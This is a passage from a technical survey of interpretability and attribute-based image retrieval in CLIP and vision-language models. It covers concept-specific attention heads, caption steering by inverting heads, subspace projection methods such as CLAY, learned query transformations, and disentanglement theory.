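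Three other models show the same pattern, though the number of heads required varies. On MNIST, inverting eight heads reduces accuracy to 0.20 of its normal value in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.25 in Gemma3-12B, but only to 0.97 in LLaVA-NeXT-13B. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy falls to 0.26 with 16 heads and to zero with 32. Inverting 32 random heads also reduces accuracy on traffic signs, to 0.41 in Gemma3 and 0.38 in Qwen2.5-VL, so part of the effect of large selected sets in these two models is general damage.

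It is less clear what the model loses when these heads are inverted. Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy, so a model that scores zero on MNIST may be always choosing a wrong digit, or it may no longer write any of the category names. The second explanation is plausible because the heads were selected for outputs that match these names, and inverting them makes the names less likely. The experiment would then show which heads help the model write "seven", not which heads recognise a 7. However, the researchers selected the heads by their outputs at the image patches, before the model writes anything, which supports the view that the heads are involved in recognition. Inverting the heads only at those patches would help separate the two explanations, and Basile and his co-authors suggest this kind of intervention for future work.

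### Colours, sentiments and quantities in captions

The captioning experiments involve attributes closer to those used in image search. LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote one-sentence captions for photographs from Flickr30k. Basile and his co-authors used lists of words for colours, sentiments and quantities to select heads, then either inverted these heads or multiplied their outputs by five. They counted the listed words in the captions and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with those people wrote for the same picture. All values in the table are relative to the unmodified model.

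| Attribute | Heads | Inverted: words | Inverted: CIDEr | Times five: words | Times five: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| | 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| | 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 0.93 |
| | 16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| | 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
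| | 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| | 32 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

Inverting eight heads removes almost three quarters of the colour words and nine tenths of the sentiment words, with little harm to the captions. In one example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" becomes "A small dachshund wearing a sweater." Inverting random heads leaves the frequency of these words unchanged or slightly higher, with medians from 1.00 to 1.32 times the original. Inverting heads chosen with the logit lens is much less effective, and 76% of the colour words remain after inverting 16 of them.

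The side effects are largest for colours and quantities, where CIDEr falls by up to a fifth. Some of that fall is unavoidable because human captions often mention colours and numbers, so a caption without them matches less well even if the rest is perfect.

LLaVA-NeXT-13B behaves much like the smaller LLaVA model, and inverting 32 of its colour heads leaves 7% of the colour words. In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, the method usually works best with few heads. Inverting eight colour heads leaves 14% of the colour words in Qwen2.5-VL and 33% in Gemma3, but inverting 32 leaves 44% and 106% respectively. Inverting random sets of 32 heads badly degrades the captions in both models, with median CIDEr values of 0.38 and 0.25. The researchers point out that these models have fewer heads. They also left out settings in which inverting or amplifying the selected heads reduced CIDEr to half or less, so the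 published results for these two models are somewhat favourable.

Counting colour words shows whether the model mentions colour, but not whether it names the right one. With the quantity heads amplified, "Two women walking dogs on leashes" turns into "Three people walking two dogs on leashes," so at least one of these captions has the number of people wrong. Similarly, a head could raise the chance of every colour word equally, adding colour words to the captions without encoding any colour in the picture. Such a head would be useless for search, which needs outputs that differ between a black dog and a white one. The explained variance is some evidence that the colour heads are not like this, at least if the average output is removed first, because a head with the same output for every picture has no variance to explain. A direct test would check whether a head's output favours "black" for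 pictures of black things.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured what a head's output reveals about the image it came from. They studied prompts with several images, where the model must first identify the image the question is about. They call the heads that do this "image retrieval heads". These heads pick out one image among several, whereas the visual retrieval heads that Park, Choi and colleagues studied pick out a region within an image.

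Their test set has 6,000 prompts. Each contains five or six COCO photographs, separated by unrelated text, and a question such as which of four captions describes the image with a zebra. Only one photograph shows a zebra, but all four captions mention one, so the model has to use the right photograph to answer. The researchers examine each head at token position $p$, the last mention of "zebra" in the prompt. The head's output there, $o_p$, depends on how much attention the head gives each token and what information it takes from that token.

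The first criterion uses only the attention weights. Like PHS, it adds up the attention to a region, here a whole image, and counts how often the correct image has the largest sum. Heads that do well are pointer heads. The second criterion uses only the output. For every head, the researchers trained two small linear maps, $F$ for the head's output and $G$ for the average $e_i$ of an image's tokens, so that matching pairs have a high cosine similarity:

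$$s_i^{\text{writer}}=\cos\big(F\,o_p,\;G\,e_i\big).$$

They then counted how often the correct image ranks first among 1,200 held-out images. Heads that do well on this test are writer heads.

They applied both criteria to the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each of which has 1,152 heads. The best pointer head is L21.H10 in all four models. It finds the right image in 87% to 92% of prompts, while a typical head succeeds in about 20%, close to chance. The best writer heads find the right image among the 1,200 in 47% to 60% of cases, while the median head does so in 8% to 10%.

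That median is far above chance for 1,200 images, but it may not reflect any information from the pictures. The prompt contains the word "zebra", and choosing at random among pictures of the right category would succeed about 6% to 9% of the time. To rule out this explanation for the top heads, Park, Yu and colleagues retrained the maps on the marked object alone and let them choose only among objects of the same category. The top 100 heads still found the right object in 42% to 48% of cases. Their outputs therefore contain details of the particular zebra, though the test doesn't show whether these concern its colour, pose or something else.

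The two criteria select quite different heads. The top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers have only 35 to 47 heads in common, compared with about nine expected if the rankings were unrelated. Heads that attend to the right image about equally often can have very different writer scores. Among heads that pick it in 30% to 40% of prompts, the 90th-percentile writer score is about four times the 10th-percentile score. This supports Kadir and Sonntag's doubt about choosing heads by attention alone.

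To see which heads the model relies on, the researchers set heads' outputs to zero while the model answered yes-or-no questions from another benchmark, Visual Haystacks. A typical question is whether the image that contains a sofa also contains a bottle. The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a fifth model, in percentage points relative to zeroing the same number of random heads.

| Images in the prompt | Normal accuracy (%) | Heads zeroed | Pointer and writer | Pointer only | Writer only |
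|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1 | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 30 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

Heads that meet both criteria matter most, and heads that are only writers hardly matter. The four main models show the same order on average. InternVL3.5-8B is a partial exception, because when the prompt has at least five images, zeroing 25 or more of its pointer-only heads does at least as much damage as zeroing heads that meet both criteria.

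The heads that meet both criteria have an advantage in this comparison. They include L21.H10, the strongest pointer, in each of the four main models, and the researchers zeroed them in order of pointer rank. Their larger effect may therefore come partly from stronger pointing rather than from the combination of pointing and writing. A fairer test would match the two groups by pointer score. The random heads also come from the whole network and from only three draws, but the contrast with the writer-only heads doesn't depend on them.

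The weak effect of writer-only heads on the model's answers matters less for attribute search, which needs only the heads' outputs. Those outputs identify the picture even if the answers don't depend on them.

### From concept heads to image search

None of these experiments searches an image collection by one attribute. *Head Pursuit* changes what a model writes. Park, Yu and colleagues compare a single head, L21.H10, with dedicated search models. With ten images in the prompt, the head finds the right one in 79% to 84% of cases, compared with 57% for CLIP and 65% for the similar model SigLIP. But it locates a named object among images that the model processes together, and its success rate falls to between 68% and 78% with twenty images, so this wouldn't scale to a collection of thousands. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), which uses the attention weights of selected heads to re-rank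 results, has the same limitations.

The closest method to such an image search is a classifier described by Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*. It compares the outputs of selected heads by cosine similarity, as an image search would. Using about 20 labelled examples per category, they record every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they average the outputs within each category and test how often the nearest average gives the right label. They keep the 20 most accurate heads, fewer than 5% of the total, and classify new images by a vote among these heads. On questions with four possible categories, this raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 83.2% to 99.6% on flowers and from 85.3% to 97.5% on birds. CLIP scored 92.8% on flowers and 97.8% on birds.

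Mitra and colleagues compare each image with a category average. Averaging over 20 images of black things in different places largely cancels out the effect of place, so leakage does less harm than in a search that compares two photographs.

Searching a collection by attribute with heads from a text-generating model therefore appears to be untested, although the methods it needs exist. One could choose colour heads with SOMP, or with Mitra and colleagues' procedure on images labelled by colour, add up the heads' outputs over the image patches, and compare images by the cosine similarity of these sums. In models that process the prompt from left to right, a question placed after the image can't affect the outputs at the patches, so the system would need to process each image only once. The user with the black dog could then compare the mAP for colour with that of random heads in the same layers,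 to learn whether heads that make a model write "black" can also be used to find black things.

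## Isolating an attribute in the finished embedding

Searching with selected heads requires their separate outputs, but many image collections are stored only as finished embeddings. The main alternative is to look for directions along which the finished embeddings vary with the chosen attribute, which requires no access to the model's internals. A colour search then compares images only along the colour directions.

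### How strongly object category dominates

These methods have to overcome CLIP's emphasis on the kind of object in a picture. The clearest measurements come from Clevr-4, a collection of about 10,000 computer-generated images of simple solid objects. Shape, colour, texture and count each have ten roughly equally common values, so a random ranking would score about 10. The gap between shape and colour that *CLAY* reports for plain CLIP comes from this collection, where texture and count score about as low as colour. On more realistic generated pictures of vehicles, shoes, bags and chairs, CLIP's ViT-L scores 70.3 for these four categories but only 12.9 for ten colours, barely better than a random ranking.

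Fioresi and colleagues found that two Clevr-4 images of the same colour have an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for two images of different colours. A same-colour pair is more similar than a different-colour pair about 70% of the time. For count, the equivalent rate is 58%, where 50% would mean no relation. Colour does affect the embedding, but a difference in shape easily outweighs the 0.04 gap.

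A third test uses synthetic pictures of cars. Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models*, report that CLIP scores 72.3 for finding the same car model, 5.8 for the same car colour and 6.8 for the same background colour. The scores are MAP@R, a stricter version of mAP that counts only the first $R$ results when there are $R$ correct images. Part of the gap is because there are six car models but 18 colours.

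A low score means only that colour has little influence on the ranking. The embedding may still encode colour, in directions that other attributes outweigh.

### From trained masks to lists of words

The idea of keeping only part of an embedding predates CLIP. In 2017, Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos introduced Conditional Similarity Networks, which learn a mask for each attribute that selects some of the embedding's dimensions. In 2023, Vaze, Carion and Misra published GeneCIS, a benchmark whose queries each combine an image with a short text. Searching by one attribute corresponds to its "focus on" queries, which ask for images that share a named attribute with the query image. The benchmark also has "change" queries, which ask for images that differ from the query image in a stated way. According to *CLAY*, most later research took up the "change" queries.

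Both projects trained their models on examples, whereas *InDiReCT* (Kobs, Steininger and Hotho, 2022) needed only sentences. For car colour, it used sentences such as "a red car", "a blue car" and "a white car". These differ only in colour, so their CLIP embeddings should vary mainly along colour directions. *InDiReCT* trained a matrix to compress the sentence embeddings to 128 numbers and reconstruct them with as little change in angle as possible. Training usually took less than a minute on a laptop. It then applied the same matrix to the image embeddings, on the assumption that changing a colour shifts image and sentence embeddings in similar directions.

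The results depend heavily on the attribute. In Kawarada and colleagues' tests, the method raises CLIP's score from 72.3 to 86.3 for car model and from 12.1 to 26.8 for clothing category, but only from 5.8 to 7.6 for car colour. One likely reason is that the car and the background both vary in colour. A red car on a blue background and a blue car on a red background contain the same two colours, so directions learned from colour words may not distinguish the two images.

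### Projecting on the span of attribute words

There is also a version that requires no training. Put the embeddings of $K$ attribute words in the rows of a matrix $A$, each scaled to length 1. Their span is the subspace of all their combinations. For an image embedding $v$, written as a row, the closest point in that subspace is

$$v_{\text{proj}}=vA^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}A.$$

The product $vA^{\top}$ gives the inner product of the image with each word. The Gram matrix $AA^{\top}$ contains the inner products of the words with one another. If the words were all at right angles, it would be the identity matrix, and the simpler formula $vA^{\top}A$ would give the same result. Real attribute words overlap, so the simpler formula counts what they share more than once.

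Suppose "red" has the embedding $(1,0)$ and "orange" has $(0.8,0.6)$. These two words span the whole plane, so the projection should leave every vector in the plane unchanged. Take an image at $(0,1)$. Its inner products with the words are 0 and 0.6, and the simple formula returns $0.6\times(0.8,0.6)=(0.48,0.36)$, which points in quite a different direction. The inverse Gram matrix corrects the weights:

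$$(0,\;0.6)\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx(-1.33,\;1.67),$$

and $-1.33\times(1,0)+1.67\times(0.8,0.6)$ gives back $(0,1)$. The error matters for search. A second image at $(1,0)$ is at right angles to the first, so their cosine similarity is 0. The simple formula moves the second image to $(1.64,0.48)$, and the similarity becomes 0.94.

Fioresi and colleagues tested both formulas on Clevr-4, first changing only the query. Unmodified CLIP averaged 33.8 across the four attributes, the simple formula 15.9 and the corrected one 43.8. When they transformed the stored embeddings too, the simple formula averaged 52.8 and the corrected one 55.6.

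It may seem odd that projecting the database helps at all. If $P$ is the matrix of the corrected projection, then $P$ is symmetric and $P^2=P$, so for a query $q$ and a database image $d$

$$\langle Pq,\,d\rangle=\langle Pq,\,Pd\rangle .$$

Projecting the database therefore leaves the inner product unchanged and affects only the cosine's normalisation, which now divides by the length of $Pd$ instead of $d$. Without this correction, images with a long colour part can rank high even when their colour matches the query poorly. The correction adds about 12 points on Clevr-4.

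### Leakage between word subspaces

Projection removes other attributes only if their directions are at right angles to the chosen ones. In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for colour and the second for the kind of object. Black is 1 and white is −1. A dog is 3 and a car is −3, with larger values because the object matters more. Suppose the colour words span a single direction. The table gives each picture's position along that direction when the direction is exactly the colour axis, $(1,0)$, and when it is tilted towards the object axis, at $(0.8,0.6)$.

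| Picture | Embedding | Along (1, 0) | Along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | (1, 3) | 1 | 2.6 |
| White dog | (−1, 3) | −1 | 1.0 |
| Black car | (1, −3) | 1 | −1.0 |

The black dog matches the black car along the colour axis, but it matches the white dog along the tilted direction that the system uses as "colour". With these sizes, a tilt of just over 18 degrees reverses the order.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, found that the subspaces for different attributes generally overlap in CLIP-like models. They built subspaces from descriptions of several attributes, and every pair overlapped more than randomly oriented subspaces of the same size. In one example, they searched by colour from a picture of gear-shaped objects. Plain CLIP returned only gear shapes. After projection onto the subspace built from colour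 words, the search still returned several gears of the wrong colour.

Their remedy has two parts. First, they apply singular value decomposition to the text embeddings, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation in the embeddings they explain. For colour, the leading directions separate colours well, but later ones separate colours less well and shapes better, so the researchers cut the list where the curve of explained variance bends most sharply. Second, they remove the subspaces of unwanted attributes from the image embedding before projecting it. In the invented example, removing the object axis leaves the pictures at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Projecting them onto even the tilted direction then gives 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8, so the black car matches again.

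Removing a subspace that overlaps the colour subspace also removes some of the colour information. Wang and colleagues therefore rate each candidate by $G(1-L)$, where $G$ is the share of the image vectors' squared length that lies in the candidate subspace and $L$ is the share of the target subspace that it covers. A shape subspace with $G=0.4$ and $L=0.1$ scores 0.36, while a broader one with $G=0.5$ and $L=0.4$ scores 0.30. Grouping images by the resulting vectors gave scores that were on average 22% higher than those of an earlier method that describes each image by its similarity to the attribute words.

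### CLAY

*CLAY*, from April 2026, also builds a subspace from text, and corrects for the shape of CLIP's joint space. Scaled to length 1, all embeddings lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, with texts and images in separate, fairly narrow regions. A search by action, for example, works as follows.

1. ChatGPT-5 writes about 100 short prompts for the attribute, such as "a photo of running" and "a photo of jumping". CLIP's text encoder embeds them.
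2. The system computes the average of these embeddings and scales it to length 1. Call it $\mu$.
3. It maps every text embedding $x$ to the tangent space at $\mu$, the flat space that touches the sphere at that point:
$$\log_\mu(x)=\frac{\theta}{\sin\theta}\,\big(x-\langle x,\mu\rangle\,\mu\big),\qquad \theta=\arccos\langle x,\mu\rangle .$$
The result points from $\mu$ towards $x$, and its length is the distance between them along the sphere.
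4. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the mapped texts vary. The system keeps the first 50, which explain over 80% of the variance, and forms the projection matrix $P$.
5. It rotates all the image embeddings so that the average of the database lands on $\mu$. The rotation preserves every distance and angle between images.
6. It maps the rotated query and database images to the tangent space, multiplies them by $P$, and ranks them by cosine similarity.

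The tangent map subtracts the part of each text embedding that lies along $\mu$, which removes much of what all the prompts share, such as the phrase "a photo of". After the rotation, it also removes much of what the images in the database have in common. This is similar to subtracting a head's average output before searching with it.

The projection matters more than the corrections. For the smaller ViT-B on Clevr-4, the mAP averaged over the four attributes is 28.4 without any change. It rises to 43.8 with projection alone, 43.9 with the tangent map added, and 46.0 with the rotation as well.

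The researchers tested the method on Clevr-4, on Stanford 40 (photographs of people performing 40 actions, some of them also labelled by location and mood) and on seven collections with labels such as dog breed or aircraft model. They also made two collections with an image generator, one of 7,325 pictures of objects and one of 6,745 pictures of people. For these, they combined the attribute values systematically and removed faulty pictures by hand, so colour and category vary almost independently, which is necessary for testing leakage. In every collection, they used a tenth of the images as queries and the rest as the database. The table gives the mAP for ViT-L.

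| Collection | Attribute | Number of values | Plain CLIP | CLAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clevr-4 | Shape | 10 | 71.1 | 79.5 |
| | Colour | 10 | 17.1 | 64.8 |
| | Texture | 10 | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| | Count | 10 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
| Generated objects | Category | 4 | 70.3 | 95.1 |
| | Colour | 10 | 12.9 | 47.2 |
| Generated people | Age | 3 | 47.3 | 68.9 |
| | Action | 5 | 55.0 | 81.9 |
| | Background | 5 | 39.1 | 82.3 |
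| Stanford 40 | Action | 40 | 45.3 | 68.9 |
| | Location | 10 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| | Mood | 4 | 54.0 | 63.2 |

Colour and background improve most, while texture and count stay close to the random score of 10. SigLIP does little better on these two, with 25.6 for texture and 25.8 for count. Scores also rise for attributes that CLIP already handles well, such as dog breed, which goes from 49.1 to 87.0. Part of this gain may come from the language model's list of breeds, which probably includes many of the breeds in the test.

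The prompts for two attributes can go into one list. In searches for pictures that match in both colour and category, this raises ViT-B's score from 11.6 to 35.9. Each of GeneCIS's "focus on" queries about attributes has one correct image. ViT-B ranks that image first for 17.8% of the queries without CLAY and 24.4% with it. The model that accompanied GeneCIS, which needed training, reaches 19.5%.

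### Learning the transformation from labelled images

If texture improves so little, either the finished embedding contains little about texture or the words point in the wrong directions. Fioresi and colleagues, in work from July 2026, learned the directions from labelled images instead, and their results favour the second explanation. They trained a small network that takes the CLIP embedding of an attribute's name, such as "color", and produces a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$. These define an affine transformation of the query:

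$$q'=Wq+b .$$

CLIP itself stays fixed. For each training batch, the system picks an attribute and transforms every image embedding $v_i$ into $v_i'$. If $S_i$ is the set of images in a batch of $N$ that share image $i$'s value for the attribute, the main quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\log\frac{e^{\langle v_i',v_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle v_i',v_k\rangle/\tau}} .$$

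The first term of the training loss is small when each transformed image embedding is close to the untransformed embeddings of images that share its attribute value and far from the others. A second, weaker term pulls the transformed embeddings towards the text embedding of the correct value. Because training compares transformed with untransformed embeddings, a search can transform the query and leave the database embeddings unchanged.

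The matrix is the essential part of the transformation. With a shift alone, the score of a database image $d$ would be $\langle q,d\rangle+\langle b,d\rangle$. The second term is the same for every query, so it can't raise the scores of black things for a black query and white things for a white one. A learned shift alone raised the average on Clevr-4 only from 33.8 to 35.4, while the full transformation reached 77.6.

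The next table compares the methods on each attribute for ViT-L, with only the query transformed. "Projection" uses the formula with the inverse Gram matrix and the exact names of the values in the dataset. ShotBench consists of images labelled for framing and lighting.

| Collection | Attribute | Plain CLIP | Projection | Learned transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clevr-4 | Shape | 79.5 | 73.1 | 99.4 |
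| | Colour | 23.0 | 67.4 | 93.4 |
| | Texture | 19.0 | 20.4 | 75.9 |
| | Count | 13.9 | 14.2 | 39.3 |
| Stanford 40 | Action | 49.8 | 72.2 | 89.3 |
| | Location | 40.2 | 44.9 | 83.9 |
| | Mood | 41.2 | 32.3 | 85.7 |
| ShotBench | Camera angle | 34.5 | 24.6 | 52.7 |
| | Shot size | 22.7 | 22.6 | 45.8 |
| | Average of all seven attributes | 25.2 | 21.4 | 41.0 |

Plain CLIP's scores differ somewhat from those in *CLAY*, which divided the images differently, so small differences between the two tables mean little. The difference for texture is too large to explain this way. One linear transformation raises the texture score from 19.0 to 75.9, so the finished embedding contains information about texture, but projection on the exact texture names recovers little of it. For mood and camera angle, projection does worse than plain CLIP. The score for count stays fairly low even with labels, which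 suggests that the embedding contains less information about count, at least in a form that a linear transformation can use.

The learned transformation has a large advantage in this comparison because its labelled training images come from the same collections as the test images and have the same attribute values. Fioresi and colleagues also left one colour at a time out of training and then searched for that colour. The average over ten colours was 58.0, compared with 22.9 for plain CLIP and 93.9 when the training included every colour. Green reached 91.9 and purple 90.2, but blue reached only 33.1 and cyan 32.6. A network not trained to separate blue from cyan may place them together. The 58.0 average is also below the 67.4 that projection achieves without labelled images, although projection was given the name of every colour.

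The gains are much smaller still on ordinary photographs. The researchers applied a network trained on Clevr-4, Stanford 40 and ShotBench to COCO photographs that a text-generating vision-language model had labelled. Colour rose from 19.7 to 24.7, count from 30.5 to 34.8 and location from 36.6 to 47.1. Every attribute they tested improved, but colour gained only 5 points, compared with 70 on Clevr-4. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the automatic labels, or from photographs with several prominent colours.

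### What the learned transformation keeps

To locate the attribute information that $W$ extracts from the embedding, Fioresi and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to $W$. They kept the directions that account for 95% of its strength and compared search within this subspace with search in its complement, the directions at right angles to it. Search in the kept subspace was far better than with the original embedding, while search in the complement performed very poorly. The attribute information that cosine similarity can use is therefore concentrated in a limited set of directions.

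This test does not measure leakage, because the kept subspace could contain other attributes too. Another experiment suggests that it does. When they applied the colour transformation to the object photographs in CIFAR-10 and classified each image by its five nearest neighbours, accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 97.7% before the transformation. Object category had lost influence relative to colour, but it still determined which images were closest.

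Fioresi and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since the transformation preserves general visual structure. In their example, a picture of a blue aeroplane stays closest to other blue aeroplanes, then to blue cars, and is furthest from a yellow aeroplane. For the user with the black dog, the results would be black dogs first, then black cars and cats. The mAP for colour would be perfect, although the ranking would still depend on animal category. Someone who wants variety among the first ten results would need to suppress the category further.

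### Compared with selecting heads

The two approaches differ in what a system must have ready before a user names an attribute.

| | Selected heads | Projection on words | Learned transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Sentences or word lists, and unlabelled images to score the heads | A list of words | Images labelled by attribute |
| Stored for each image | Separate head outputs, or one sum per attribute | The ordinary embedding | The ordinary embedding |
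| For a new attribute | Choose heads, and encode the images again if their separate outputs are missing | Write a new list | Add labelled images and train again |

A million ViT-L embeddings take about 3 GB, at 768 numbers of four bytes each. Storing the outputs of the 64 late heads separately would take 64 times as much, or nearly 200 GB. Storing only the 64 numbers from which each head builds its output would reduce this to about 16 GB. Fioresi and colleagues estimate that methods that transform the database need 14 times the storage for 14 attributes. That holds if the system keeps a transformed copy for each attribute, but the system can instead apply a projection when the user searches, as CLAY does.

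On Stanford 40, the learned transformation came close to its best results with only six labeled training images per value. But labeling six images for each value of every attribute that users might ask about is still a lot of work, and Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is limited to the range of attributes it saw in training.

A third option is to encode every image again for the chosen attribute. *FocalLens* (2025) trains CLIP's image encoder to accept the user's instruction as an extra token. Kawarada and colleagues prompt a text-generating vision-language model to describe, say, the image's colour in one word, and use the model's internal state at the end of the prompt as the embedding. With a model that contains the same CLIP encoder, this scores 14.7 for car colour, about twice the score of Kobs and colleagues' method. In *Towards Text-Guided Attribute-Disentangled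 Multimodal Representation Learning*, Wei, Katakol and colleagues have the model write a description of the object, style or background, then average its internal states over the reply.

Encoding the images again for each attribute can be more accurate, but it is slow. In *CLAY*'s comparison, a version of Qwen3-VL built for embeddings scores 60.2 on Clevr-4 when it receives the attribute along with every image, while CLAY with ViT-L scores 47.3. On a database of only 100 images, the Qwen3-VL model takes 12.7 seconds for each new attribute, while CLAY takes about a tenth of a second once it has the ordinary embeddings.

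Whether selecting heads or selecting directions is more accurate remains open. Neither *CLAY* nor Fioresi and colleagues include head selection in their comparisons, and neither Gandelsman and colleagues nor Balasubramanian and colleagues report comparable retrieval scores for their image searches. The closest evidence is a classification test by Basile and colleagues, in which a linear map on the final embedding did about as well as reweighting directions inside the heads, except on house numbers.

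A system that stores each head's output could combine the two approaches. To isolate colour, it could add up the outputs of the colour heads and then project the sum onto colour directions. Selecting heads can separate attributes that different heads add along the same direction, and projection can then separate attributes that one head adds along different directions.

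## How separately the models store concepts

Whether a colour search should select heads or directions depends partly on how well the model separates colour from other attributes. Saying that a model "stores colour in head A" can mean that one can read colour from A's output, that A encodes nothing but colour, or that no other part of the model encodes colour. A hypothetical model with two heads, A and B, shows that each can be true without the others. Each of its pictures shows one red or blue cube or sphere.

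| A's output varies with | B's output varies with | Can one read colour from A? | Does A encode nothing but colour? | Is colour absent outside A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing | Colour | No | Yes | No |
| Shape | Shape | No | No | Yes |
| Colour | Colour and shape | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour and shape | Shape | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is trivially true because a head with a constant output encodes no information, and so none about anything other than colour. The third is trivially true because the model has no colour information anywhere, including outside A. The last two rows are the practical cases. Searching by colour requires the fourth, where A encodes only colour, regardless of what B encodes. To delete colour from the model, one needs the fifth, where removing A would remove all the colour information.

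Lists of texts and component scores mostly show that one can read an attribute from a head. The ablations in CLIP showed that location isn't confined to a few heads. It is hardest to show that a component encodes only one attribute, because one has to check every other attribute that might matter.

### What training can guarantee

Before CLIP, many researchers trained models on images alone, hoping each number in the learned vector would represent one factor, such as colour or size. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised learning can't guarantee this without assumptions about the model and the data.

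The simplest case has two factors, colour $a$ and size $b$, which vary independently and both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new quantities by rotating them 45 degrees:

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The numbers $u$ and $v$ also vary independently and follow the same distribution as $a$ and $b$. A model that describes every picture by $u$ and $v$ therefore accounts for the collection as well as one that uses $a$ and $b$, even though $u$ and $v$ each mix colour with size. Looking at more pictures doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies. By the general theorem, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution unchanged.

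Captions can single out a colour direction that the pictures alone did not. Suppose people write "red" whenever $a$ is high, whatever the size. A small red thing with $a=1$ and $b=-1$ and a large blue thing with $a=-1$ and $b=1$ both have $u=0$, so $u$ alone can't predict the caption. A model that has to match pictures with captions must therefore recover $a$, which is $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. This works only for attributes that people mention and that vary separately from one another. If every red thing in the collection were also large, "red" would fit a mixed direction just as well.

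Even then, CLIP's training objective does not determine which head encodes colour, because it depends only on the sum of all the contributions. If one head added some vector and another subtracted it, the embedding and the training loss would stay the same. Any specialisation among heads must therefore come from something else, such as the architecture, the way training proceeds or the structure of photographs. Basile and colleagues, including Locatello, suggest that specialised heads may overcome the theoretical problem, but say it isn't clear why heads specialise or whether they do so systematically.

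The theorem rules out a guarantee that arbitrary models and data will yield separate concepts, but it doesn't settle what a particular architecture learns from real photographs. DINO was trained without labels or text, and some of its components track location or animal category fairly well by Balasubramanian and colleagues' scores. So captions may help with separation, but some specialisation evidently develops without them.

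### Separate subspaces in the finished embedding

Wolff, Brendel and Wolff (2023) made one of the strongest claims for separation in *The Independent Compositional Subspace Hypothesis for the Structure of CLIP's Last Layer*. They hypothesise that CLIP represents an image by combining visual attributes, each stored in an independent subspace at right angles to the others. They found five such subspaces, for colour, size, count, camera view and pattern, which were essentially orthogonal to one another and to the subject of the image.

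This seems to conflict with Wang, Lyu and colleagues' 2026 finding that subspaces built from descriptions of different attributes overlap more than random ones. The results may differ because a subspace depends on the method used to build it. For example, descriptions of colours and shapes share words and sentence patterns, which can put common directions into both subspaces.

Orthogonality is also weak evidence that a model stores two concepts separately. In the 768 dimensions of ViT-L's joint space, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.04$, so even unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. Information about one concept can also leak into another concept's subspace when the two subspaces are orthogonal. Suppose an image's coordinate in the colour subspace is $c+0.5s$ and its coordinate in the shape subspace is $s$, where $c$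 stands for colour and $s$ for shape. The colour coordinate then changes with shape, even if the subspaces are orthogonal. Testing for this leakage requires varying the shape while keeping the colour fixed and checking whether the colour coordinate changes.

Other work supports a looser form of the hypothesis, in which embeddings behave roughly like sums of concepts. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) uses simple linear operations on CLIP's embeddings for classification, debiasing and retrieval. *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) constructs subspaces for nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and a separate one for artistic style. Removing the style subspace from CLIP's representation removes the style from a CLIP-based generator's pictures. The style information the generator uses must therefore lie mostly in that subspace, which could also contain other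 information.

*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) tests the sums numerically. It represents "red" by the average CLIP embedding of all images with red objects, and does the same for two other colours, three shapes and the nine combinations. A linear model then uses the scores for individual concepts, such as "red" and "sphere", to predict whether their combination is present. On CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes, the mean average precision is 0.971 out of 1.

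### A red cube beside a blue sphere

If an embedding were purely a sum of separate concepts, it would lose some information about pictures with several objects. If red, blue, cube and sphere have one coordinate each, a red cube is $(1,0,1,0)$, a blue sphere is $(0,1,0,1)$, and a picture of both is their sum, $(1,1,1,1)$. A blue cube beside a red sphere gives $(0,1,1,0)+(1,0,0,1)$, which is also $(1,1,1,1)$. The embedding records which colours and shapes are present but not which colour belongs to which shape. Linking each colour to its shape is called binding, and a model that can't do it is often called a bag of words or a bag of concepts.

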